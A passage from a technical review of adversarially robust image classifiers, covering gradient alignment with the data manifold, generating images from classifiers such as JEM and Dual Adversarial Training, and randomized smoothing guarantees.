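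Their second theorem narrows the direction further. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which does not. In photographs of cats and dogs in assorted places, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. Formally, the signal is the smallest set of pixels for which the remaining pixels have the same distribution in every class. They prove that the ideal classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor.

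The proof writes the overall score as an average of the class-conditional scores:

∇ log p(c | x) = ∇ log p(x | c) − Σ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j),

where the sum runs over all classes j. If a background pixel contributes −0.7 to the score of cats and also to that of dogs, then for any posterior, say 90% cat and 10% dog, the average is −0.7 as well. Subtracting it leaves zero.

This step, and so the theorem, holds if the signal and the distractor are independent of each other within each class, but the definition of a distractor does not guarantee that. Suppose an object pixel has the value x₁, which is the label (+1 or −1) plus the brightness of the lighting plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. A background pixel has the value x₂, which is the brightness of the lighting alone. The background is independent of the label, so it counts as a distractor. But the ideal logit is 2(x₁ − x₂), because subtracting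 x₂ corrects for the lighting, and its gradient is as large in magnitude on the background as on the object.

Some datasets also have no distractor. In plain handwritten digits, the whole digit matters and the rest of the image is blank. If a filter's training photographs of weapons came mostly from shop catalogues, their white backgrounds would be part of the signal, and the ideal gradient for those data would highlight the backgrounds. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that gradients look right to people if and only if they lie on the signal manifold, the part of the data manifold that concerns the label.

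### Why training would remove the off-manifold part

Neither a gradient penalty nor Gaussian noise favours any direction, so it is not obvious why robust training should act mainly off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues point to the way a penalty combines with the rest of the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, the loss with a gradient penalty of strength λ is

cross-entropy + λ‖∇_on f‖² + λ‖∇_off f‖².

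Training computes the cross-entropy only at real images. To separate cats from dogs, the classifier's output has to change along the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold gradient eventually lowers accuracy. The off-manifold gradient doesn't affect predictions on real images, so training can shrink it without lowering accuracy on them. This argument assumes that the network can change one gradient component without the other, although both depend on the same weights. It also implies that accuracy will fall once the penalty is strong enough to reduce the on-manifold gradient.

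In a linear model, whose gradient is its list of weights, the separation is exact. If the data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, the weights split into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part doesn't change predictions on the data, but it increases weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length of the weights, so the best solution sets it to zero. The remaining weights are a weighted sum of training examples, and no perturbation perpendicular to the subspace, however large, affects the output.

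Without such a penalty, training can leave the perpendicular part unchanged. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) analysed networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Each training step moves the first-layer weights only in directions that the data contain, so their perpendicular components keep their random initial values. In this model, those values cause the noise in an ordinary network's gradient.

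With high probability, the gradient perpendicular to the data is at least the square root of kℓ/(2md), where k/m is the fraction of hidden units active for the input and ℓ/d is the fraction of directions perpendicular to the data. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variance. If the rest are treated as perpendicular to the data and half the units are active, the gradient is at least 0.48. Under further conditions, one small perturbation perpendicular to the data changes the classification of many inputs at once. Adding weight decay or starting from smaller weights makes the network more robust. The proofs cover data on a linear subspace and networks in which only the first layer is trained.

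Newer theory treats robust training as a way of choosing between equally good classifiers. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied a close variant of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer. As the dataset and the network grow, and the perturbation limit and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it minimises the average size of the gradient plus a measure of complexity.

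This resembles the reduction that Srinivas and colleagues argue is possible without increasing the loss, but the theorem assumes that data occur everywhere in the input region, so there is no off-manifold space. Cross-entropy therefore already has a unique lowest-loss function. The choice among lowest-loss functions matters for losses such as absolute error, under which many outputs are equally good wherever both classes are equally likely.

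The theorem does explain another feature of the pictures, their sparsity. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the relevant size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute values, and minimising that sum favours gradients with only a few large entries. Lunk and colleagues found such sparse gradients in deep ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even when the perturbation limit was low enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged. Training with a limit on the total length of the perturbation did not make the gradients sparser. Some of the clean look of robust gradients may therefore come from the kind of limit used in training and have little to do with the data.

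Robust training could also improve the on-manifold gradient, because it discourages fine ripples like those in the example from Sahu and colleagues, who recommend training methods that make a classifier smoother.

### Measurements on trained networks

Srinivas and colleagues offer experiments, not a proof, that robust training makes deep networks insensitive off the manifold. They trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 by four methods, each at many strengths: a gradient penalty, a penalty on changes in the output under noise, training on noisy images, and adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's total length. They estimated the manifold's tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. Theirs used 128 numbers, so the estimated tangent space had 128 dimensions. They then perturbed images by a fixed amount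 on or off the manifold and measured how much the output changed.

With little or no robust training, off-manifold perturbations changed the output more than on-manifold ones. As training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same, until on-manifold perturbations had the larger effect. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply, as the gradient-penalty argument predicts. The pattern was similar across training methods.

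The reversal is a weaker result than it may seem. The estimated manifold has 128 directions, and 2,944 directions lie off it, 23 times as many. A random off-manifold perturbation of fixed length is spread thinly over all of them. If small on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same length move the output equally, the off-manifold part still makes up about 96% of the gradient's squared length, the same as for a gradient in a random direction. If the on-manifold perturbations move the output more, the gradient favours the manifold more than chance would, but most of it may still point off the manifold.

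The best test of whether the gradients look right would compare them with those of the ideal classifier, but nobody has one for photographs. Srinivas and colleagues instead compared them with the score from a diffusion model, reasoning that both should lie along the same manifold. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two pictures produce in AlexNet, an older image network, and tracks human judgements of similarity well. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with the strength of robust training up to an intermediate strength, then declined. It also rose with robustness among ready-made ImageNet classifiers. When the team trained networks to greater strengths on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, both similarity and accuracy eventually fell.

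The score is an imperfect stand-in for an ideal classifier's gradient. By the identity, that gradient is a difference of scores, so it should lack the background that a single score includes. The experiment also used the gradients of logits before their conversion to probabilities, taking the predicted class's logit on ImageNet and the sum over all classes on CIFAR-10. Srinivas had himself shown with Fleuret that cross-entropy does not determine such gradients, so any resemblance to the score must come from something else in the training or the architecture.

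The comparison is also visual, so a high similarity does not establish that two gradients have the same length or direction. The researchers chose the diffusion model's noise level beforehand to get the best possible score, and used that level for every classifier on a dataset, regardless of the noise each classifier had trained on. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares internal activations instead, and reports that more robust CIFAR-10 classifiers resemble a diffusion model more closely. But many of these classifiers had trained on large numbers of synthetic images, and the paper notes that the more robust ones also tend to be more accurate on clean images, which could explain the trend.

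Srinivas and colleagues ran a test with handwritten digits that uses neither the autoencoder nor the diffusion model. They placed a letter "A" above or below each digit at random, so they knew which half of the image was the distractor. They then added noise to only the digit or only the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This supports the idea that robust training reduces sensitivity to irrelevant content, at least when that content is one fixed letter.

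### Three regimes of robustness

From these curves, Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and their gradients look noisy. Networks in the Bayes-aligned regime, named after the ideal classifier given by Bayes' rule, are also accurate but respond less to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones, and their gradients most resemble the score. Excessively robust networks have also stopped responding to on-manifold changes, including some that alter the correct label, so they lose accuracy and their gradients resemble the score less. Srinivas and colleagues advise against training a network to be more robust than the ideal classifier, and they criticise benchmarks that reward robustness without distinguishing between on-manifold and off-manifold changes.

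Nobody knows how robust the ideal classifier is for real photographs, and an ideal classifier need not be robust at all. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a case in which the label is +1 or −1 and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. The case also has many weak features, say 10,000, each with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a variance of 1. Averaging the weak features gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each of them by 0.08 against the label reverses their average, and accuracy falls below 1%. A linear classifier trained adversarially uses only the strong feature, so it is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

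In that example, robust training moves the classifier away from the ideal one. The weak features carry information about the label, so sensitivity to them is not an off-manifold artifact. "Bayes-aligned" therefore describes what happened on these image datasets, and other data may have no regime in which robust training produces that alignment.

### An explanation from energies

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, had approached the same phenomenon through energies. Besides the energy E(x) that others had read from the log-sum-exp of the logits, they use an energy E(x, c) for each class c, equal to minus its logit. The cross-entropy is then

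E(x, c) − E(x).

Zhu and colleagues found that attacking an image raises the energy E(x, c), and that the next training step lowers it at the attacked input. After many repetitions, the energy around real images is low and fairly flat. In an ordinary classifier, the energy around a real image is steep and its low region lies away from the image, so following the gradient downhill soon produces unrealistic images.

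In their account, random noise has the same effect but is less efficient, because it finds high-energy inputs only by accident. They call this "blind" adversarial training and predict that it needs larger perturbations. To test this, they trained classifiers at three noise levels, all with almost the same accuracy, and generated images from each. At a noise level of 8/255 of the brightness range, objects were hard to recognise. Ships became visible at 16/255, and cars and birds were recognisable too at 24/255.

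A familiar problem with this account is that cross-entropy fixes only the difference between the two energies. Zhu and colleagues saw a sign of this in training, where E(x, c) fell consistently at the attacked inputs while the changes in E(x) fluctuated around zero. Their other evidence is a score-matching loss, where lower is meant to be better. The loss was 6.97 for the ordinary classifier, 2.83 for the adversarially trained one, and 0.023 for one also trained to fit the energy. But by their formula, a constant energy would get exactly 0, and the true score would get a negative value. The improvement could therefore come from gradients becoming smaller without pointing in a better direction.

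The direction of flattening can explain why the gradient's similarity to the score peaks and then declines as training gets stronger. Flattening the energy off the manifold removes noise from the gradient, but flattening it too much along the manifold removes the features that identify the class. Flatness alone cannot explain the decline, since stronger training should keep making the energy flatter.

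### Far from the data

Both explanations concern the neighbourhood of real images, but in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random pixels. They followed the gradient of a class's log probability until the network was more than 90% confident. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real images of one class vary substantially in only about 10. Across 18 networks, the number of dimensions was lower for more robust networks, but it still averaged about 250 for the most robust.

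Most of the images still looked like noise. This is consistent with the measurements near real photographs, because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident even when they classify a photograph correctly, so inputs that pass the 90% threshold are unlike most real photographs. In the most robust network shown, which withstood attacks on 71% of test images, the three classes with the lowest-dimensional regions did produce recognisable animals: horse (140 dimensions), dog (133) and deer (80).

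## How well classifiers can generate images

A generative model usually means a model that people can draw samples from. By the identity above, even an ideal classifier has only part of what sampling needs, so researchers have to test whether classifiers can generate by producing images and measuring them. Some have sampled from robust classifiers without modifying them. Others have paired a classifier with a diffusion model or added a loss that trains it to generate, and most of the good results come from these additions.

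### Climbing the logit of a robust classifier

The simplest procedure is to choose a class, start from some image, and change the pixels step by step so that the classifier becomes more confident in that class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did this with an adversarially trained 50-layer ResNet and no other network. Because the same starting image always leads to the same result, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixels of each class's training images and drew random starting images from it. They then followed the gradient, staying within a set distance of the starting image.

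In theory, both the starting image and the distance limit matter. Climbing the one-dimensional filter's logit led ever further from the data, because the gradient lacks the overall score. The fitted bell curve is a crude substitute for that score. It contains the average colours of the class and how its pixels vary together. The distance limit keeps the image from drifting too far.

The resulting ImageNet pictures were varied and recognisable, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. With small changes to the procedure, such classifiers also filled in missing parts of photographs and turned sketches into pictures. They could also turn horses into zebras, as long as they had learned to recognise the animals. A classifier that relies on backgrounds is little help in making this change, a problem that Santurkar's team encountered.

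Two standard measures of image quality gave opposite verdicts on these pictures. Both use Inception, an ordinary classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The Inception Score is

exp(average of KL(p(c | x) ‖ p(c))),

where p(c | x) is Inception's prediction for a generated image, p(c) is its average prediction over all of them, and KL measures how much the two differ. The score is 1 if every image gets the same prediction. It would reach 1,000 if Inception were certain about every image and used all classes equally often. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, fits one multivariate bell curve to Inception's internal activations for the generated images and another to those for real images, then measures the distance between the curves, so lower is better.

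On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 332 for real training images. But their FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain the high Inception Score by noting that the images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the Inception network is likely to classify them with high confidence. The score increases with that confidence and doesn't depend on how closely the images resemble real ones. FID is the better guide here, though it also relies on the Inception network.

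### Changing only the sampling

In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) took published robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and changed only the method of generating images from them. For each class, they computed the average training image and the principal components, which are the main ways images of the class differ from that average. Each starting image was the average plus a random mix of these components. The sampler then took very small steps to lower the class energy, which is minus the class's logit, and added a little random noise at each step. Part of each movement carried over into the next, which sped up the descent. The energy fell until it was about average for training images of that class.

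The FID depended heavily on the starting image. With a classifier trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, starting from random pixels gave an FID of 357, a bell curve for each class gave 65, and principal components gave 97. With a classifier trained against attacks that limit the perturbation's total length, the bell curve gave 28 and the principal components gave 31. Compared with the bell curve, the principal components worsened the FID but improved the Inception Score, from 8.75 to 8.97 with the second classifier. Mirza and colleagues prefer the principal components because the bell curve produced oversaturated colours.

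More robust classifiers did not reliably generate better images. Among classifiers with the per-pixel limit, an older one that withstood attacks on 49% of test images had an FID of 72, while the most robust one, which withstood attacks on 71%, had a worse FID of 97. Mirza's team suspects the loss used to train many newer classifiers explains this. Classifiers trained with it need more steps to produce a meaningful image.

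The most robust classifier achieved the headline FID of 31. Much of its training data consisted of millions of images generated by a diffusion model, so this result is not purely a by-product of robustness. An older network with ordinary adversarial training and the total-length limit had an FID of 45.

A classifier may not need much robustness to be useful for generating images. *MAGIC* (2022) uses what it calls a quasi-robust classifier, trained against only small perturbations. The classifier's gradients are structured, and it remains accurate enough to classify images too. This agrees with the earlier finding that gradients look best at intermediate strengths of robust training.

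### Images from ordinary networks

In *Discriminative Score Function*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced images from standard public models that had no robust training. They used a ResNet classifier, the object detector DETR, and DINOv2, which learned general-purpose image features without labels. When generation started from noise, the ResNet tended to produce single objects, and DETR produced scenes with several object-like regions.

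The method does not follow the gradient of a class logit. At each step it makes two randomly altered copies of the current image, and the network computes features h₁ and h₂ for them. The loss is

1 − cos(h₁, h₂),

which is zero when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The method then calculates the gradient g of this loss with respect to the network's weights θ. Training on the image would move the weights in the direction −g. The method changes the pixels to bring −g, rescaled separately in each layer, closer to the direction of θ itself.

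The reason for this target is that a network's weights are largely the sum of all its training updates. If training used weight decay of strength ρ and has settled at a solution, the average gradient over the training set satisfies

average gradient + ρθ = 0,

so the average update points exactly along θ. An image whose own update points the same way has something in common with the training data as a whole. The equation holds for the loss that the network actually trained on, though, and Lee's team substitutes the loss on altered copies because it also falls during training. They describe θ as a practical stand-in for the average update, and not an exact one.

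"Score" in the method's name is likewise an analogy. The derivation replaces the score with a distance to the data manifold, then replaces that distance with one between directions in weight space. It does not prove that the resulting vector is the gradient of a log density, and it does not use the identity for noise-trained classifiers.

Still, the images are evidence against any broad claim that a network must be robust before one can generate images from it. An ordinary network's weights evidently contain a good deal of information about its training images. Robust training has the narrower effect of making such information visible in the plain input gradient. Even in an ordinary network, that gradient has some use, since a second classifier recognised the intended class in most of the images that Srinivas and Fleuret generated from one.

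The altered copies may provide some robustness in another way. The alterations include cropping, added noise, colour changes and blanking out part of the image, and they are chosen at random again at each step. Pixel changes that help only for one exact arrangement of pixels therefore tend to cancel out over many steps. Kaur and colleagues got a similar benefit from averaging gradients over noisy copies, although their network had also trained on noise. Some of Lee's runs also penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which directly suppresses static.

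Lee and colleagues do not report what happens without the alterations or the penalty, so it is unknown how much these contribute to the images. But the alterations and penalty cannot explain everything in the images. The ResNet's analogue clocks repeatedly showed 10:10, and its images of plates included wine glasses and other dishes. Cropping and noise contain no information about clocks, so these details must come from the network.

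The paper reports neither an FID nor an Inception Score, and its evidence of image quality is a set of selected pictures. It measures how well the generated images work for quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and needs sample images to choose the right ranges. Calibrated with 100 generated images, a 4-bit version of DINOv2 correctly classified 58.9% of test images by comparing their features with those of labelled images. Accuracy was 58.0% with 100 real photographs and about 8% with pure noise. The generated images therefore produce activations in realistic ranges. But they came from the network they were used to calibrate, and they need not look realistic to work well for calibration. Lee's team does not present the method as a replacement for diffusion models.

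### A robust guide for a diffusion model

Classifier guidance gives the classifier a smaller job, because a diffusion model supplies the score that it lacks. At each step, the sampler adds

s × ∇ log p(c | x_t, t)

to the diffusion model's own direction. Here x_t is the partly denoised image, t indicates its noise level, and s is a scale that the user chooses. The classifier has to work at every noise level, so it trains on noisy images and receives t as an input.

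In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) trained an adversarially robust classifier to guide a diffusion model. They added Gaussian noise to each ImageNet photograph, attacked the noisy image, and trained the classifier to give the original label. The attack took at most seven steps and stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake. Without this early stop, heavy noise combined with a full attack could overwhelm the classifier at the start of training.

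They then generated 50,000 images at 128 by 128 pixels, using the same diffusion model with different guides. In the table, precision is the fraction of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones, and recall is the fraction of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones.

| Guide | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
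| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Robust noise-trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Most of the improvement in FID comes from adding a guide. Making the guide robust lowers FID by another 0.12 and, like adding the guide, increases fidelity but reduces variety.

This experiment is not a direct test of the difference-of-scores identity. The diffusion model already received the class label, so an ideal diffusion model would need no guide. Adding the classifier's gradient uses the label a second time and favours images that are especially easy to recognise. The two guides also used different scales, 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the robust one, because those scales gave the best results in a separate search for each guide.

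A classifier's gradients might also improve the FID by exploiting Inception, so Kawar and colleagues asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, each generated with the same class and random seed. The robust guide had a moderate advantage. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured it, 32.4% favoured the ordinary guide, and the rest expressed no preference.

Kawar's team also argues that adversarial training removes the freedom to change a classifier's gradients without changing its loss, since the attack depends on the gradients. This is only partly right, because adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't change the loss that the attacker maximises, so adversarial training still allows it. The added function does no harm in guidance, because it also cancels from log p(c | x_t, t). Adversarial training can plausibly remove fine ripples in the probabilities, like those in the example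 from Sahu and colleagues.

### Training the missing density

Instead of borrowing the overall score from a diffusion model, one can train the classifier to provide it. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* calls its version a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The training objective splits into two parts:

log p(x, c) = log p(c | x) + log p(x).

JEM trains a classifier to model both the probability of a label given an image and the probability of the image itself. It uses cross-entropy for the first. For the second, it defines an image's energy as the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. Training lowers this energy at real images and raises it at images the model generates. If the generated images had the same distribution as the real ones, these two effects would cancel on average.

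Training is difficult because every step needs fresh samples from the model. JEM obtains them by moving images down the energy gradient with some added noise. It continues from samples left over from earlier steps, which takes about a tenth of the computation of starting again but makes training less stable. Thiry and Guth quote JEM's developers as saying that training "can be quite unstable", and note that the method and its successors remained limited to images of 32 by 32 pixels.

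On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of the same family. The images it generated had an Inception Score of 8.76 and an FID of 38.4. The density it learned was rough, scoring 0.67 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when used to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The ordinary network's highest class probability, which needs no density model, scored 0.93.

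Thiry and Guth replaced the sampling with denoising. Their GradResNet is an 18-layer ResNet with modifications, and it computes a vector of features f(y) from a noisy image y. The class logits are weighted sums of these features, as usual. A separate output gives the log density:

log p(y) = −½ (w · f(y))² − log Z,

where w is a learned list of weights and Z is the unknown constant. Running the network forwards classifies the image. Running it backwards gives the gradient of log p(y), and Tweedie's formula turns this into a denoised image. The training loss is cross-entropy plus the denoising error, over many noise levels. Because the density has its own output, the arbitrary function in the class logits does not affect it.

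An ordinary ResNet denoises poorly when run backwards, so Thiry and Guth replaced its activation functions with smooth ones, removed most of its normalization layers and all its constant offsets, and added side connections. The resulting network, GradResNet, classified 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.1% for the same network trained only to classify and 96.5% for a standard ResNet. For noise with a standard deviation of 25 on the 0–255 brightness scale, it reduced the average squared error per pixel value from 625 to roughly 82, close to the performance of specialised denoisers. Training took 1.3 hours, compared with 36 hours for JEM on different hardware. On full-resolution ImageNet, GradResNet classified 68.6% of images correctly, about a percentage point below the standard network.

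In preliminary experiments, however, its generated images were "not on par with standard diffusion models". Good average denoising is evidently not enough for good sampling, which repeatedly applies the denoiser to images produced by its own earlier steps. Thiry and Guth suspect that the architecture is responsible. Diffusion models normally use a U-Net, which shrinks an image and then enlarges it again, and a ResNet run backwards may be less suited to representing a score. EGC, a U-Net-based model that also combines classification with denoising, reached 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 3.30.

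GradResNet also illustrates how little of the score a classifier needs. Thiry and Guth denoised one very noisy CIFAR-10 image with and without its label. The two results looked almost identical, and they had to magnify the difference 500 times to display it. That difference, divided by the noise variance, is the gradient of the log probability of the class. Nearly all of the denoising was common to both results, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

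### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, found a more stable way to train the energy. Their method, Dual Adversarial Training, adds up two losses. One is the usual adversarial training loss. The other teaches the network to separate real images from images that gradient ascent produces. It treats

D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(E(x)))

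as the probability that an image is real, where E(x) is again the energy from the log-sum-exp of the logits.

To make an artificial image, the training program takes an unrelated photograph, chooses a class at random, and changes the photograph over up to T steps to raise that class's logit. Unlike an ordinary attack, this process has no limit on the total change. The network then trains to give real images a high D and artificial ones a low D. If some changes raise the logit without making the picture realistic, the next update makes them less effective at raising it. Generation uses the same process, starting from new photographs.

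Training adds the second loss only after a first stage of ordinary adversarial training, which one can skip by downloading an existing robust classifier. On ImageNet, the second stage lasted about one pass through the training images or less. None of the repeated runs that Yin's team reports became unstable. For classifiers with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales activations using batch statistics, the team had to freeze those statistics before the second stage because otherwise the second loss oscillated and did not converge.

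In theory, the method learns the support of the data, meaning the set of images that can occur, but not how often each occurs. Suppose the ascent always found the image with the highest D. If the network gave some real images a higher D than others, the ascent would produce only those, and training would then lower their D. The best solution gives every real image a D of exactly one half, which corresponds to an energy of zero, and everything else one half or less. Common and rare images then have the same energy, so the model cannot be used to estimate densities, which Yin and colleagues acknowledge as a significant theoretical limitation.

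In practice, the ascent stops after a fixed number of steps, and different starting photographs lead to different results. Yin's team suggests that this is why the images are varied even though the theory predicts a flat energy. A good FID is therefore evidence that the method can produce realistic images, but not that its energy measures how probable an input is.

### By-product or added objective

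The second stage starts from an existing robust classifier, so the same network can be measured before and after generative training. The table gives the FID and the accuracy on clean and attacked images. Each row uses one type of attack throughout. The row for ConvNeXt, a large modern image network, uses the per-pixel limit.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
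| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% → 91.9% | 75.7% → 75.8% | 28.4 → 9.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.9% → 61.3% | 40.0% → 40.0% | 15.1 → 6.9 |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | 71.3% → 64.5% | 45.9% → 45.8% | 37.3 → 6.2 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 78.3% → 76.6% | 59.4% → 57.9% | 44.5 → 4.1 |

The images became far better while robustness hardly changed. When the second stage used a limit on total length instead, the ConvNeXt reached an FID of 3.29, about the same as VAR-d16, a dedicated image generator that scored 3.30. Larger dedicated generators do better, and the best one in the comparison reached 1.73. Longer ascents during training improved the images further but reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 40 to 50 steps lowered the FID from 9.1 to 7.6 and clean accuracy from 91.9% to 90.7%.

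The "before" figures look better than they otherwise would because the ascent starts from real photographs. Yin's team searched for the number of ascent steps that gave each network the best FID, and for the robust ConvNeXt that number was zero. Its 44.5 is therefore the FID of unaltered photographs from another dataset, and no number of steps tried improved on it. Compared with that baseline, the robust Wide ResNet's 37.3 is a small improvement and the ResNet-50's 15.1 is a large one. So robust training gives some networks generative ability, but the amount varies widely, and the ConvNeXt, the most accurate of these three ImageNet classifiers, showed none on this test.

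The gain from the second stage could also come from the extra photographs it uses. An earlier method, RATIO, trains a robust classifier to be unconfident near such outside images, but does not train it to generate images. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, robust training alone gave an FID of 33.0, RATIO gave 22.0, and the generative loss gave 15.4. The generative loss gave 9.1 once Yin's team stopped strongly distorting the real images it used. Outside images may help by themselves, but the objective matters more, and so does training the network on undistorted examples of what it should generate.

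Inception Scores again need to be interpreted with caution. One of the generatively trained networks scored 358 on ImageNet, above the 332 that Santurkar's team had measured for real training photographs, even though generated images cannot be more realistic than real ones. Yin's team thinks the high scores probably arise because the ascent directly maximises a classifier's confidence.

The results from Santurkar's team, the results for the older classifiers that Mirza's team tested, and the "before" figure for the ResNet-50 all show generative ability as a by-product of robustness. The small advantage of a robust guide is also a by-product, although a diffusion model does most of the generating in that case. JEM, GradResNet and Dual Adversarial Training owe their generative ability wholly or partly to an added loss. An added loss does not guarantee better images. JEM's FID of 38.4 on CIFAR-10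 is worse than the 28.4 of a purely robust classifier, although that classifier used real photographs as starting points, which helped.

Starting from pure noise removes that help. When Mirza's team used a highly robust CIFAR-10 classifier to generate images from random pixels, the images had an FID of 357. Yin's team trained a network to generate from noise and reached an FID of 12.0, using no outside photographs at any stage of the generative training. The network withstood attacks on 75% of test images, about as many as a classifier with robust training alone.

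## Whether robust image classifiers are harder to fool

Randomized smoothing turns a classifier's stability under random noise into a guarantee against attacks, but only those that make small changes to the input. The guarantee holds regardless of what the classifier has learned about its data, so it doesn't show whether learning the score makes a classifier harder to fool. Researchers have tested this by training classifiers' gradients to match scores and by building classifiers out of diffusion models, with conflicting results.

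### The smoothing guarantee

Any classifier, called the base classifier, can supply the votes on the noisy copies of an image. Suppose that the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, that one class wins at least a share p_A of the votes, and that no other class wins more than p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the same class then wins for every image within a distance

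R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. Distance means the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve to its left, so it is 0 for 50% and 2.33 for 99%. A two-class filter has p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two classes uses the base classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give the winning class a share p of the votes. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change. The noise in any single direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image for a share 1 − p of the noisy copies to land beyond it. If the attacker moves the image by less than that distance, more than half of the copies stay on the original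 side. Every other base classifier with the same votes is at least as hard to fool, so the same guarantee applies to it.

Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is added to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and 99% of the votes go to one class. The guaranteed radius is then 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. The noise vectors are typically about 13.9 long, 24 times that radius, but they are spread over 3,072 directions and typically move the image only 0.25 in any one of them. If the boundary is 0.58 away, only 1% of the noisy copies cross it, while an attacker who knows the direction can cross it with a change of 0.59. A classifier can therefore be almost perfectly stable under random changes of length 13.9 and still fail under a chosen change less than a twentieth as long.

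A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about 2.7/255 of the brightness range. The usual attack test on CIFAR-10 allows 8/255 per pixel value, or a total length of up to 1.74, so the certificate in this example does not cover that test.

The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, so an operator has to add noise each time the classifier is used. A filter that was trained on noisy images but runs once on each clean upload has no certificate. Noisy copies almost never land close to the original image, so the base classifier could misclassify the original while classifying 99% of the noisy copies correctly. The theorem does not require training on noise, but a base classifier trained without it would usually classify noisy copies poorly, and the votes would be too divided to give a useful radius.

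Voting is slow, and Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius they can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8 times the noise level σ, or 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Classifying a photograph without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force abstentions by altering an image to make the vote close, and the operator of a filter would have to decide whether to block or pass such images.

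More noise allows a larger certified radius but destroys image detail. With noise of 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate, and 49% of test photographs were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.5. With noise of 1.0, accuracy was 44%, and 12% of photographs were certified to a radius of 3.

The theorem does not refer to densities or scores. A classifier that labels every input "harmless" gets unanimous votes and the largest possible radius everywhere. Knowledge of the data can help only by making the base classifier more accurate on noisy copies of the inputs.

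### Training gradients towards the score

Ganz and colleagues gave a network aligned gradients without showing it any perturbed images, and then measured how hard it was to fool. They added a term to the usual cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ (1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))),

where the sum runs over the classes, f_c is the logit of class c, and g_c is the direction in which its gradient should point. The added term is zero when the two directions agree. It constrains the direction of the gradient but not its length.

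Ganz's team took the main version of g_c from diffusion models, as the class-conditional score minus the overall score. The same difference appears in the identity for noise-trained classifiers. The diffusion models provide it only for noisy images, so the team assumed it would be roughly right for clean ones too. They chose a medium noise level because the two scores are almost the same at low noise, and at high noise their difference depends little on the particular image. They also tried cruder targets that need no diffusion model, such as the direction from the image to the average image of the class.

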